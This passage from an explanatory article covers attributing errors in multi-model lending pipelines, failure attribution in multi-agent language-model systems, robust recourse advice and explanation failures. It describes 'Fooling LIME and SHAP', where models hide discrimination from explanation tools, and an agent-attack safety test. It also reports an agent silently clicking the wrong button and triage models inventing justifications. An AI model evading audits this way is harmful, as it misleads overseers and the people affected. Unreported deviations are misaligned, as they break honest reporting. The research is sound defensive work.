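|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −2 (20% to 22%) | 16 (22% to 6%) |
| B, then A | 10 (16% to 6%) | 4 (20% to 16%) |
| Average | 4 | 10 |

A gets 4 points and B gets 10, which add up to the total fall of 14. According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), the Shapley value is the only attribution method that has a particular set of four properties. For components, these properties mean that the credits add up to the whole improvement, interchangeable components get equal credit, a component whose repair never changes the error gets none, and credits for two separate error measures can be added together.

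A's credit is 4, but repairing A doesn't remove 4 points of error, whether it is done before or after repairing B. On its own, repairing A adds 2 points of error and repairing B removes 4, a total reduction of 2, but repairing both removes 14. The Shapley value splits the extra 12 points equally, so A gets −2 + 6 = 4 and B gets 4 + 6 = 10. An engineer who assumed that repairing A would remove 4 points might repair the document reader first because it was cheaper, and the error rate would rise to 22%.

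A very different system could produce the same credits. If repairing A alone cut errors to 16%, repairing B alone cut them to 10%, and repairing both cut them to 6%, A would again get 4 points and B 10. In that system, it would be quite safe to repair A first. The engineer therefore needs to keep all four error rates, not only the two credits. The credits are more useful for dividing recognition or cost between two teams after the lender has decided to make both repairs.

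The credits also depend on what counts as a repair. A perfect document reader and one that makes half as many mistakes could get very different credits. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes a similar point about features. The method is unique in theory, but researchers set up the calculation in different ways and get different answers. Neither credit covers the last 6% of errors, which remain after both repairs.

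The number of combinations doubles with each added component. A full calculation for the captioning system would need eight, but the main results cover only five because they omit repairs of two components at a time. Kästner and colleagues mention a self-driving system with 18 models. It would have 262,144 combinations, so engineers would have to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

### Explaining a decision that passes through several models

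Error rates describe many cases, but to explain one applicant's score, a lender may need to trace an input back through the earlier model that produced it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) introduced a method that explains the last model first, then divides the credit for each of its inputs among the inputs of the model before it.

Suppose the lender gets its debt figure from a credit agency. The agency estimates debt as twice the person's card balance plus 1 for each missed payment, with amounts in thousands. The applicant has a card balance of 4 and has missed 4 payments, so her estimated debt is 12. The average applicant has a balance of 4.5 and 1 missed payment, which gives 10.

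In the lending model, the applicant's debt has a SHAP value of −1.6. The agency can explain that its debt estimate is 2 above average because her missed payments add 3 and her lower card balance subtracts 1. The lender divides −1.6 by 2 to get −0.8, then multiplies each of the agency's two numbers by −0.8. Her missed payments therefore lowered her score by 2.4 points, and her lower card balance raised it by 0.8. These two effects add up to the original −1.6 and are much more informative than a single value for "debt".

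For nonlinear models, the method compares the applicant with one reference person at a time and averages the results to get an estimate. Both companies have to use the same reference people.

An attribution shows what influenced a score, but not whether any component made a mistake. Chen and colleagues got closer to finding faults by explaining a model's error instead of its prediction. They trained a model to predict deaths from health survey data, then switched weight from kilograms to pounds in some later records. Explanations of the predictions kept much the same general shape as in training. Explanations of the error showed that weight was causing wrong predictions for people who had died, but did not show the problem clearly for those who had survived. A lender could explain errors this way only for applicants whose outcomes it knows, which usually excludes the people it refused.

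### When an owner will not open its component

General-purpose explanation methods such as LIME need to run the whole series of models, which is impossible if each model belongs to a different company and none will share theirs. Chen and colleagues' method only requires each company to explain its own model's output and pass on the numbers.

Those numbers can still reveal a simple model. In the example, the lender rescales the agency's explanation by −0.8, which is exactly the lender's weight for debt, so the lender should do this step itself and not send the number to the agency. The lender, in turn, could work out the agency's formula if it knew the card balances and missed payments of a few applicants.

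If the agency refuses to explain its estimate at all, the lender's explanation has to stop at "your estimated debt". The lender can still use Nushi and colleagues' approach, which needs only a component's output. The lender could replace the agency's estimate with a debt figure from the applicant's own documents and run the lending model again. If the decision changed, the estimate mattered, but the lender would not know how the agency got it wrong.

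### Failures in teams of language-model agents

The captioning system runs each component once, in a fixed order. In many systems of language-model agents, an orchestrator makes a plan and sends instructions to other agents, such as one that browses the web. The agents take turns, sometimes for dozens of steps, and may abandon one plan and try another. A mistake at step 5 might not become visible until the final answer.

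In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways that multi-agent systems fail. It sorts them into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human annotators who used it reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had refined the definitions until people could apply them consistently, so the figure is evidence that the categories are clear, but not that annotators could trace a failure to its cause.

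The Who&When benchmark, also from 2025, contains 184 failed runs. The task is to identify the responsible agent and the exact step of the decisive error, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. Annotators worked separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They initially disagreed on about 20% of cases and were uncertain about 15% to 30%.

The best language models at the time named the right step in fewer than 10% of cases. Part of the difficulty came from the test itself. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the test from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. They then reviewed 29 cases and found the official answer uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they saw no clear error at the step the annotators had named. GPT-5 scored 7% on the uncertain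 cases and 53% on the other 15. The samples are small and the models are old, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of GPT-5's wrong answers came from doubtful labels.

One of their cases shows why people disagree about which agent to blame. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, so blaming only one is arbitrary.

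*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark, MP-Bench, for which three experts marked every faulty step in 289 failed runs, in about 346 hours of work. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement may reflect how strict each expert was, because they could mark as many steps as they liked. But the experts also disagreed about what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write a program.

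### Methods and scores in 2026

Models do better on MP-Bench, where several answers can be right. The benchmark scores a model from 0 to 1 on how well its ranking of faulty steps matches the experts' votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-designed team of agents, which averaged 33 steps, and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically designed teams. Random guessing scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models. That seems partly right, but a high score means a model agrees with experts who only read the log, and they may all be wrong about the cause.

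Small specialised models can beat large general ones at identifying the step that caused a failure. *AgenTracer* reports that a model with 8 billion weights outperformed large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports beating methods based on language models while using 79% less time than the fastest of them. StepFinder scores each step without writing any text, so it takes little compute to run on many failures but gives engineers no reasons to check.

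Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If the orchestrator takes half of the steps and causes most of the failures, a method that always blames it would score well at identifying agents, but an engineer would not learn which instruction to change.

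Other researchers avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. To create the 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro*, they replayed the beginning of a successful run, inserted one error and let the agents continue. They kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gives much better evidence that the labelled step was a cause. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as tests of single language models have suggested.

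### Whether the named step is a cause

Even with perfect labels, two definitions of a failure's cause can identify different steps. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) follows Who&When in choosing the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) chooses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

Suppose the document reader misreads the applicant's income at step 2. At step 5, a checking agent compares the figure with her bank statements but misses the discrepancy, so the lender rejects her application. Correcting either step would have led to the right decision. Step 2 is the cause under the first definition because it came earlier. Under the second definition, the cause is step 5, because until then the checking agent could still have caught the mistake. An engineer might reasonably prefer to improve the checking agent, because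 a better one could catch other errors too.

Most methods do not test whether a correction would have worked. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, reads the log and estimates which correction would have changed the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished log is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They note that the checking failures described in MAST are also common in successful runs.

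They give another example from a safety test in which attackers try to make agents do something harmful. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content came from an outside service rather than a local file. This figure mostly reflects how the designers built the test, because 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify delivered the attack that way. It is therefore weak evidence that agents trust outside services too much.

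The agents may not have caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that broken software packages, wrong permissions and badly written tasks can make a correct action look defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which classifies failures on programming problems as caused by either the agent or the task. Its best version, which could run code and tests, reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and generated plausible but unfounded justifications for the agent's actions.

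### Running the agents again with a correction

DoVer tests whether a suspected cause is right, much as Nushi and colleagues did with captions. It divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and uses a language model to suggest what went wrong in each. It then restores the system to just before the suspected mistake, edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction, and lets the agents continue. It runs each edit three times.

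Ma and colleagues counted a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit at least twice but made little or no progress. The table shows the results for web research tasks from the AssistantBench and GAIA benchmarks.

| | AssistantBench | GAIA, mixed difficulty | GAIA, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicions tested | 72 | 99 | 63 |
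| Confirmed | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| Partly confirmed | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Refuted | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Inconclusive | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% |

Re-running a task can show that a suspected cause is wrong. In one case, the language model that read the log attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file. DoVer re-ran the task with an instruction to open the file, and the agent opened it, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run. An engineer who trusted the diagnosis would have worked on the wrong problem.

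Many tests were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the correction. For instance, the browsing agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added this ability and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks on which it had been inconclusive.

When editing a suspected step rescues a failed run, this shows that the edit was enough to fix the failure, but the step may not have been the only cause. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failure. A language model may also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so an engineer should compare the edited runs with unedited ones that start from the same point.

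Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose making this comparison a standard for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. The same agent would continue from the same saved state, and only the suspected cause would differ. They cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the software to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when the agents built on their own earlier work.

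Restoring a saved state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not record the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and recording it removed every difference. The final result was the same in every case, so an engineer who checked only the outcome would have missed the differences. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show how much such differences would affect real agents. DoVer and similar methods do not report how closely their restored runs match the originals.

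Editing the log also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If an agent deleted the applicant's payslip and the engineer removed that step from its history, the agent would look for a file that no longer exists. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the engineer has to either restart from before the deletion or edit the log and restore the file.

Sometimes engineers cannot tell the possible causes apart, even with the log and further runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording such a failure as unresolved, which is safer than acting on a guess. In the two-component example, an engineer who repaired only the document reader because it seemed from a log to be at fault would raise the error rate from 20% to 22%.

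## Keeping explanations correct when components fail or change

A clearly worded explanation can fail a loan applicant if the model received wrong data, the lender has since updated the model, or the method that produced the explanation went wrong. An engineer can repair a faulty component, but the repair does not correct the letters the lender has already sent, and an applicant may spend months acting on one of them.

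### Wrong inputs

When the document reader records the applicant's income of 38 as 30, the lender advises her to cut her debt to 8.125. The advice is faithful to the model, but she only needs her record corrected. A more detailed explanation of the model would not expose the mistake, because 30 is an ordinary income and the model processed it correctly.

A provenance record would make the mistake easier to find. For each input, it lists the source document, the component and version that extracted the figure, and any later conversion. The lender could then write "income: 30,000, read automatically from the net pay line of your payslip" instead of just "income: 30,000". Someone who knows that lenders use gross pay would see the problem. The engineer can also use the record to look up every other applicant whose income came from the same version of the document reader.

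Paterakis and colleagues want explanations to show where data came from alongside checks on the model's quality. They wrote 112 questions that different users might ask about an analysis and found important gaps in what current tools can answer. Their framework is a proposal, so it does not show how many errors records of the data's origins would help people catch.

The document reader's output may also have been uncertain. Suppose it gave the reading of 30 a probability of 80% and the reading of 38 a probability of 20%. It should pass on both readings so that the lending model can score each one. The scores are −3.1 and 0.9, so there is a 20% chance that the refusal is a mistake, and someone should look at the payslip. If the document reader passed on only the likelier figure, the lending model could not account for the uncertainty. If it passed on the average, 31.6, the score would be −2.3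 and the lender would still refuse her.

The lender does not need to check every doubtful reading this way. With her debt and savings, the decision changes only at an income of 36.2, so it would be the same at 30 or 33. The advice would differ, however, because at an income of 33 she could qualify with a debt of 10 and would have to repay 2 instead of 3.875. An explanation can therefore need more accurate data than the decision it explains.

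These calculations depend on the accuracy of the document reader's probabilities. The lender can test those probabilities by having staff read a sample of payslips and checking that readings with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A simpler precaution is to list the inputs first in the letter and make the advice conditional on them: "If these figures are correct, we would have approved you with a debt of 8,000." This works even when the document reader assigns a high probability to a wrong figure.

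### Advice that expires

Suppose the figures are correct and the applicant cuts her debt to exactly 8.125. Meanwhile, defaults rise and the lender changes the constant in its formula from −10 to −10.5. Her score is now −0.5, and the lender refuses her again.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) were the first to measure how often this happens, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained models on one set of data, generated recommendations for the people the models rejected, retrained the models on newer or corrected data, and counted the recommendations that no longer worked. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, retraining a logistic regression invalidated 97% of the recommendations from Ustun and colleagues' method and 98% of those from Wachter and colleagues'. The model was about 95% accurate both before and after retraining. For boosted trees on the same records, fewer than 1% of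 recommendations failed.

Correcting errors in the training data can have the same effect. Rawal and colleagues retrained a support vector machine, a linear model, on a version of a German credit dataset in which researchers had corrected coding mistakes. Every recommendation from Ustun and colleagues' method then failed, while none from Wachter and colleagues' method did. The results vary too much to give a typical failure rate, but they show that a developer cannot tell from a model's accuracy whether old advice still holds.

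Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that recommendations that are easier to follow are more likely to fail. The easiest change takes a person only just past the decision boundary, so she can end up on the wrong side if the boundary moves slightly.

### Leaving a margin

The obvious remedy is to recommend a change that goes past the boundary. If the lender expects the constant to fall no lower than −10.5, it can advise the applicant to reduce her debt to 7.5. She then repays 4.5 instead of 3.875 and qualifies under both formulas.

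Robust recourse generalises this idea. Let θ stand for the numbers in the model, and Θ for the range of models that the lender might use by the time she reapplies. The problem is then

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f_θ(x + a) = +1 for every θ ∈ Θ and a ∈ A(x)

The solution is the easiest change that works for every model in the range. A margin also helps someone who narrowly misses her target. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) treats such near misses as a separate problem from model changes.

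The choice of Θ largely determines how much more the applicant must repay. Suppose each of the three weights can also change by up to 0.05. In the worst case, the weights become 0.45, −0.85 and 0.25 while the constant falls to −10.5. She would then have to repay 7 to bring her debt down to 5, almost twice the repayment needed under the current formula. But the numbers are unlikely to all change to her disadvantage at once. If the weights can change by only 0.05 in total, the worst case is that the whole change falls on the weight for income, her largest figure, and she only needs to reduce her debt to 5.625.

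*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) points out that no recommendation can work after every possible model change. It instead requires a recommendation to work for a randomly chosen future model with at least a set probability, such as 90%.

### What robustness costs

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, the first method for this problem. ROAR finds the model change that most damages the current recommendation, adjusts the recommendation to withstand it, and repeats. The table shows results for logistic regression. The small-business loans come from California, and the updated model used data from a different period. For German credit, the update used the corrected data. Cost is the total change in a person's features, after scaling.

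| Method | Small-business loans: cost | Still valid after update | German credit: cost | Still valid after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 3.57 | 31% | 1.02 | 54% |
| Ustun and colleagues | 1.50 | 16% | 0.85 | 53% |
| ROAR | 3.14 | 98% | 3.13 | 94% |

On German credit, robust advice required three to four times as much change. On the business loans, it required twice as much change as Ustun and colleagues' method but less than Wachter and colleagues' method, which was also fragile.

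Some of the extra effort that ROAR demands comes from imperfect optimisation. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives a way to compute the best possible recommendation for linear models and logistic regression when the total change in the weights is limited. As in the example with income, the worst case then changes only one weight, so the method can solve a separate, easier problem for each weight moving up or down and keep the best result. On two lending datasets, ROAR's recommendations scored between 21% and 2,500% worse than this method's on a measure that combines effort with the worst-case risk of refusal. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, for which the method uses a linear approximation.

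Researchers had usually tested each method against the kind of model change it was designed for. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested eight methods against the same eight kinds of change, including retraining on resampled data, adding new data, starting training from different random weights and changing the network's size. The tests used small neural networks and four datasets. The table gives results for one of these datasets, HELOC, which covers home-equity borrowers. The success rate is the share of changed models on which a person's advice still worked, averaged over everyone who asked for advice. Anyone who got no advice, or advice that failed even on the original model, counts as 0%. Distance is the average change the advice requires per feature, relative to how much that feature usually varies.

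| Method | How it allows for change | Success rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It does not | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| RBR | Plans for the worst of several data distributions | 65.2% | 0.487 |
| Nearest neighbour | It does not | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| ROAR | Plans for the worst small change in a linear approximation | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | Tests random small changes to the weights | 93.8% | 0.363 |
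| BetaRCE | Tests a set of retrained models | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | Checks every weight change within a narrow range | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX | Moves towards an approved person in a stable region | 100.0% | 0.959 |

About half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed. RobX avoided this by requiring about 2.2 times as much change. A stricter version raised the distance to 1.367 but was no more reliable.

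APΔS was reliable on HELOC, and its counterfactuals required the least change. On a medical dataset, however, only 11% of its counterfactuals survived retraining from a different random start, though 94% survived small changes to the weights. APΔS estimates the size of likely changes from trial updates, and its estimates were about six times as large on HELOC as on the medical data, which may explain the difference. Its formal guarantee covers only small weight changes, which altered just under 1% of predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data. A lender considering a product described as "guaranteed robust" therefore needs to know which changes the guarantee covers.

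RobX got its perfect score on HELOC in tests where most of the changed models were trained on much the same data as the originals, but a lender retrains partly because the economy has changed. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that existing robust methods become less reliable as trends in the data grow stronger. Kostrzewa and Zięba also ignored immutable features, so some recommended changes may be impossible to make.

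Newer methods are meant to make the trade-off easier to control. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for advice that holds across the many models that fit the data almost equally well. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set how strongly a group of models must favour approval on average, and change that setting without retraining.

### When applicants' actions change the model

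When people follow a model's advice, their actions can also lead to the model update that invalidates it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that uses a model to screen software engineers, partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and candidates who followed the advice are rejected again.

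The same could happen to the lender if applicants moved their debts to relatives. Low reported debt would no longer predict repayment, and the retrained model would give it less weight. Applicants who had actually repaid their debts would then score lower, along with those who had hidden theirs.

König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse with a method that recommends only changes that make people better qualified. In a simulation of college admissions based on real grades, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% among people who had followed counterfactual or causal-recourse advice, but did not change it among those who had followed the improvement-only advice. The researchers made changing a sign of ability easier than improving the ability itself, so the size of the drop reflects a difficult case. The improvement-only method also needs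 causal knowledge that lenders often lack.

In Altmeyer's simulations, the boundary moves the other way. People who follow advice join the approved group in the training data, and each retraining then makes approval easier. A bank ends up lending to more people, who are less creditworthy on average, and may stop offering advice. The two results differ because König and colleagues model whether the advice improved people's qualifications. A lender can tell which case applies by tracking whether people who followed its advice repay.

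### Who should bear the risk

Robust recourse requires the applicant to do more so that the lender remains free to change its model. In the simplest example, she repays an extra 625 in case the constant falls. The lender could bear that risk instead by promising to approve her if she reaches a debt of 8.125 within six months and her income and savings have not fallen. If the constant then changed to −10.5, the lender would approve a few people with scores between −0.5 and 0.

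Rawal and colleagues stress that a lender must be able to honour its recommendations, or it will harm applicants and lose credibility. A lender can do this without predicting the future by promising to honour each recommendation until a set date. The promise becomes expensive if the lender changes its model because many borrowers have started to default, so the period would need to be short.

The lender also knows more about its next model than any outside researcher. Before switching, it can run the new model on every target it has promised and count how many would be rejected. It can then honour those promises or write to the people affected before they spend more money. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses predictions about the future model to reduce the effort needed to follow robust advice. A lender with a draft of its next model could supply a much better prediction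 than a guess.

A margin also hides the exact boundary from a rival, because a target of 7.5 is inside the approved region. This protection is slight for advice that tolerates small errors in a person's figures. Otto and colleagues proved that a rival can copy a linear model from such robust counterfactuals by also obtaining one ordinary decision for each. Nearest-neighbour advice can reveal another customer's record, because it may use that record as its target.

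### When the explanation method fails

An explanation method is also a component, and it can fail even when the data and the model are fine. One sign is instability, where almost identical people get very different explanations. In the running example, the applicant's easiest change is to repay debt if repaying a thousand is 1.59 times as hard as earning a thousand more, but to raise her income if it is 1.61 times as hard. Either change would work, but a tiny revision to the lender's estimate of this ratio switches the advice she gets.

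More complicated models can make this worse. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) notes that common search methods can give radically different counterfactuals for very similar inputs, and proposes offering several varied ones. This helps applicants but reveals more of the model. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes how someone could deliberately train a model to produce drastically different counterfactuals for slightly different inputs.

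Stability is not always desirable, however. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) argues that whether explanations should reflect small changes depends on how people will use them. If the applicant's debt falls from 8.2 to 8.1, the lender should change its refusal to an approval. But if only the random sample that LIME draws around her changes, her explanation should stay the same.

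Disagreement between two methods also needs care, because SHAP and the gradient can rank the same features differently without either being wrong. It is more worrying when two runs of LIME explain the same applicant's result differently, or when a counterfactual tool recommends a debt level at which the model would still reject her.

An owner can also make an explanation method fail on purpose. LIME and SHAP both query a model with altered inputs, many of which do not resemble real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building models that discriminated by race or sex on realistic records but not on the altered ones. The resulting explanations hid the discrimination in tests on data about defendants, communities and German borrowers. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

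This attack would not deceive an auditor who looked at decisions about real people, because the model has to discriminate in those decisions to have any effect. Approval rates by group would reveal a model that decided by race alone. An auditor who suspects subtler discrimination could compare real applicants from different groups who have similar finances. An explanation from the owner's software should never be the only evidence that a model is fair.

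### Checking an explanation before sending it

The lender can test attributions as well as targets by changing the inputs and running the model again. If a letter attributes −1.5 points to the applicant's savings, raising the savings from 5 to the average of 10 must add 1.5 points. In a nonlinear model, changing one input may not change the score by that input's SHAP value, so the lender should test the exact claim it makes in the letter.

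Running the target through a group of retrained models also gives some warning that an update may invalidate the advice. BetaRCE does this with 32 models, and its advice still worked on more than 91% of the changed models for every dataset and every kind of change that Kostrzewa and Zięba tried. The evidence for this check is fairly good, at least for small neural networks and ordinary retraining. The check does not protect against a misread payslip, because all 32 models would receive the same wrong income.

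The lender also has to check the inputs. It can record the conditions under which it tested each component and flag cases outside them. If a document reader was tested only on printed payslips, a person should review handwritten ones, and an income of 3,800 thousand probably has a misplaced decimal point. Slack and colleagues trained a standard classifier to tell real records from artificial ones, and a lender could use a similar classifier to find unusual applications. But none of these checks would flag an incorrect income of 30 thousand, because that value is plausible. To catch that error, the lender needs a second source, such as the applicant's bank statements or the applicant herself.

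When a check fails, the lender can send a simpler explanation that it still trusts. If the retrained models disagree about a target, it can send the inputs and reasons without the target. If two readings of a payslip lead to different decisions, a caseworker should read the payslip before the lender sends anything. If the explanation method gives unstable results, the lender should tell the applicant: "We could not confirm which change would lead to approval. These are the figures we used, and a member of staff will review your application."

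This sequence of fallbacks is a proposal. Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark assumes that every input is correct, and it does not include caseworkers or people reading letters. Before relying on the sequence, a lender could insert known errors into a sample of old applications and count how many errors the checks catch and how many correct applications they delay. If the checks flagged 50 of every 1,000 refusals and 20 of those were mistakes, the extra work would probably be worthwhile. If they flagged 500 to find the same 20, staff might start approving the results without reviewing them.

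The lender can withhold a target it does not trust, but American and European law often require it to give its reasons. If it has no reliable reasons to give, it should have a caseworker decide rather than let the model refuse the applicant.
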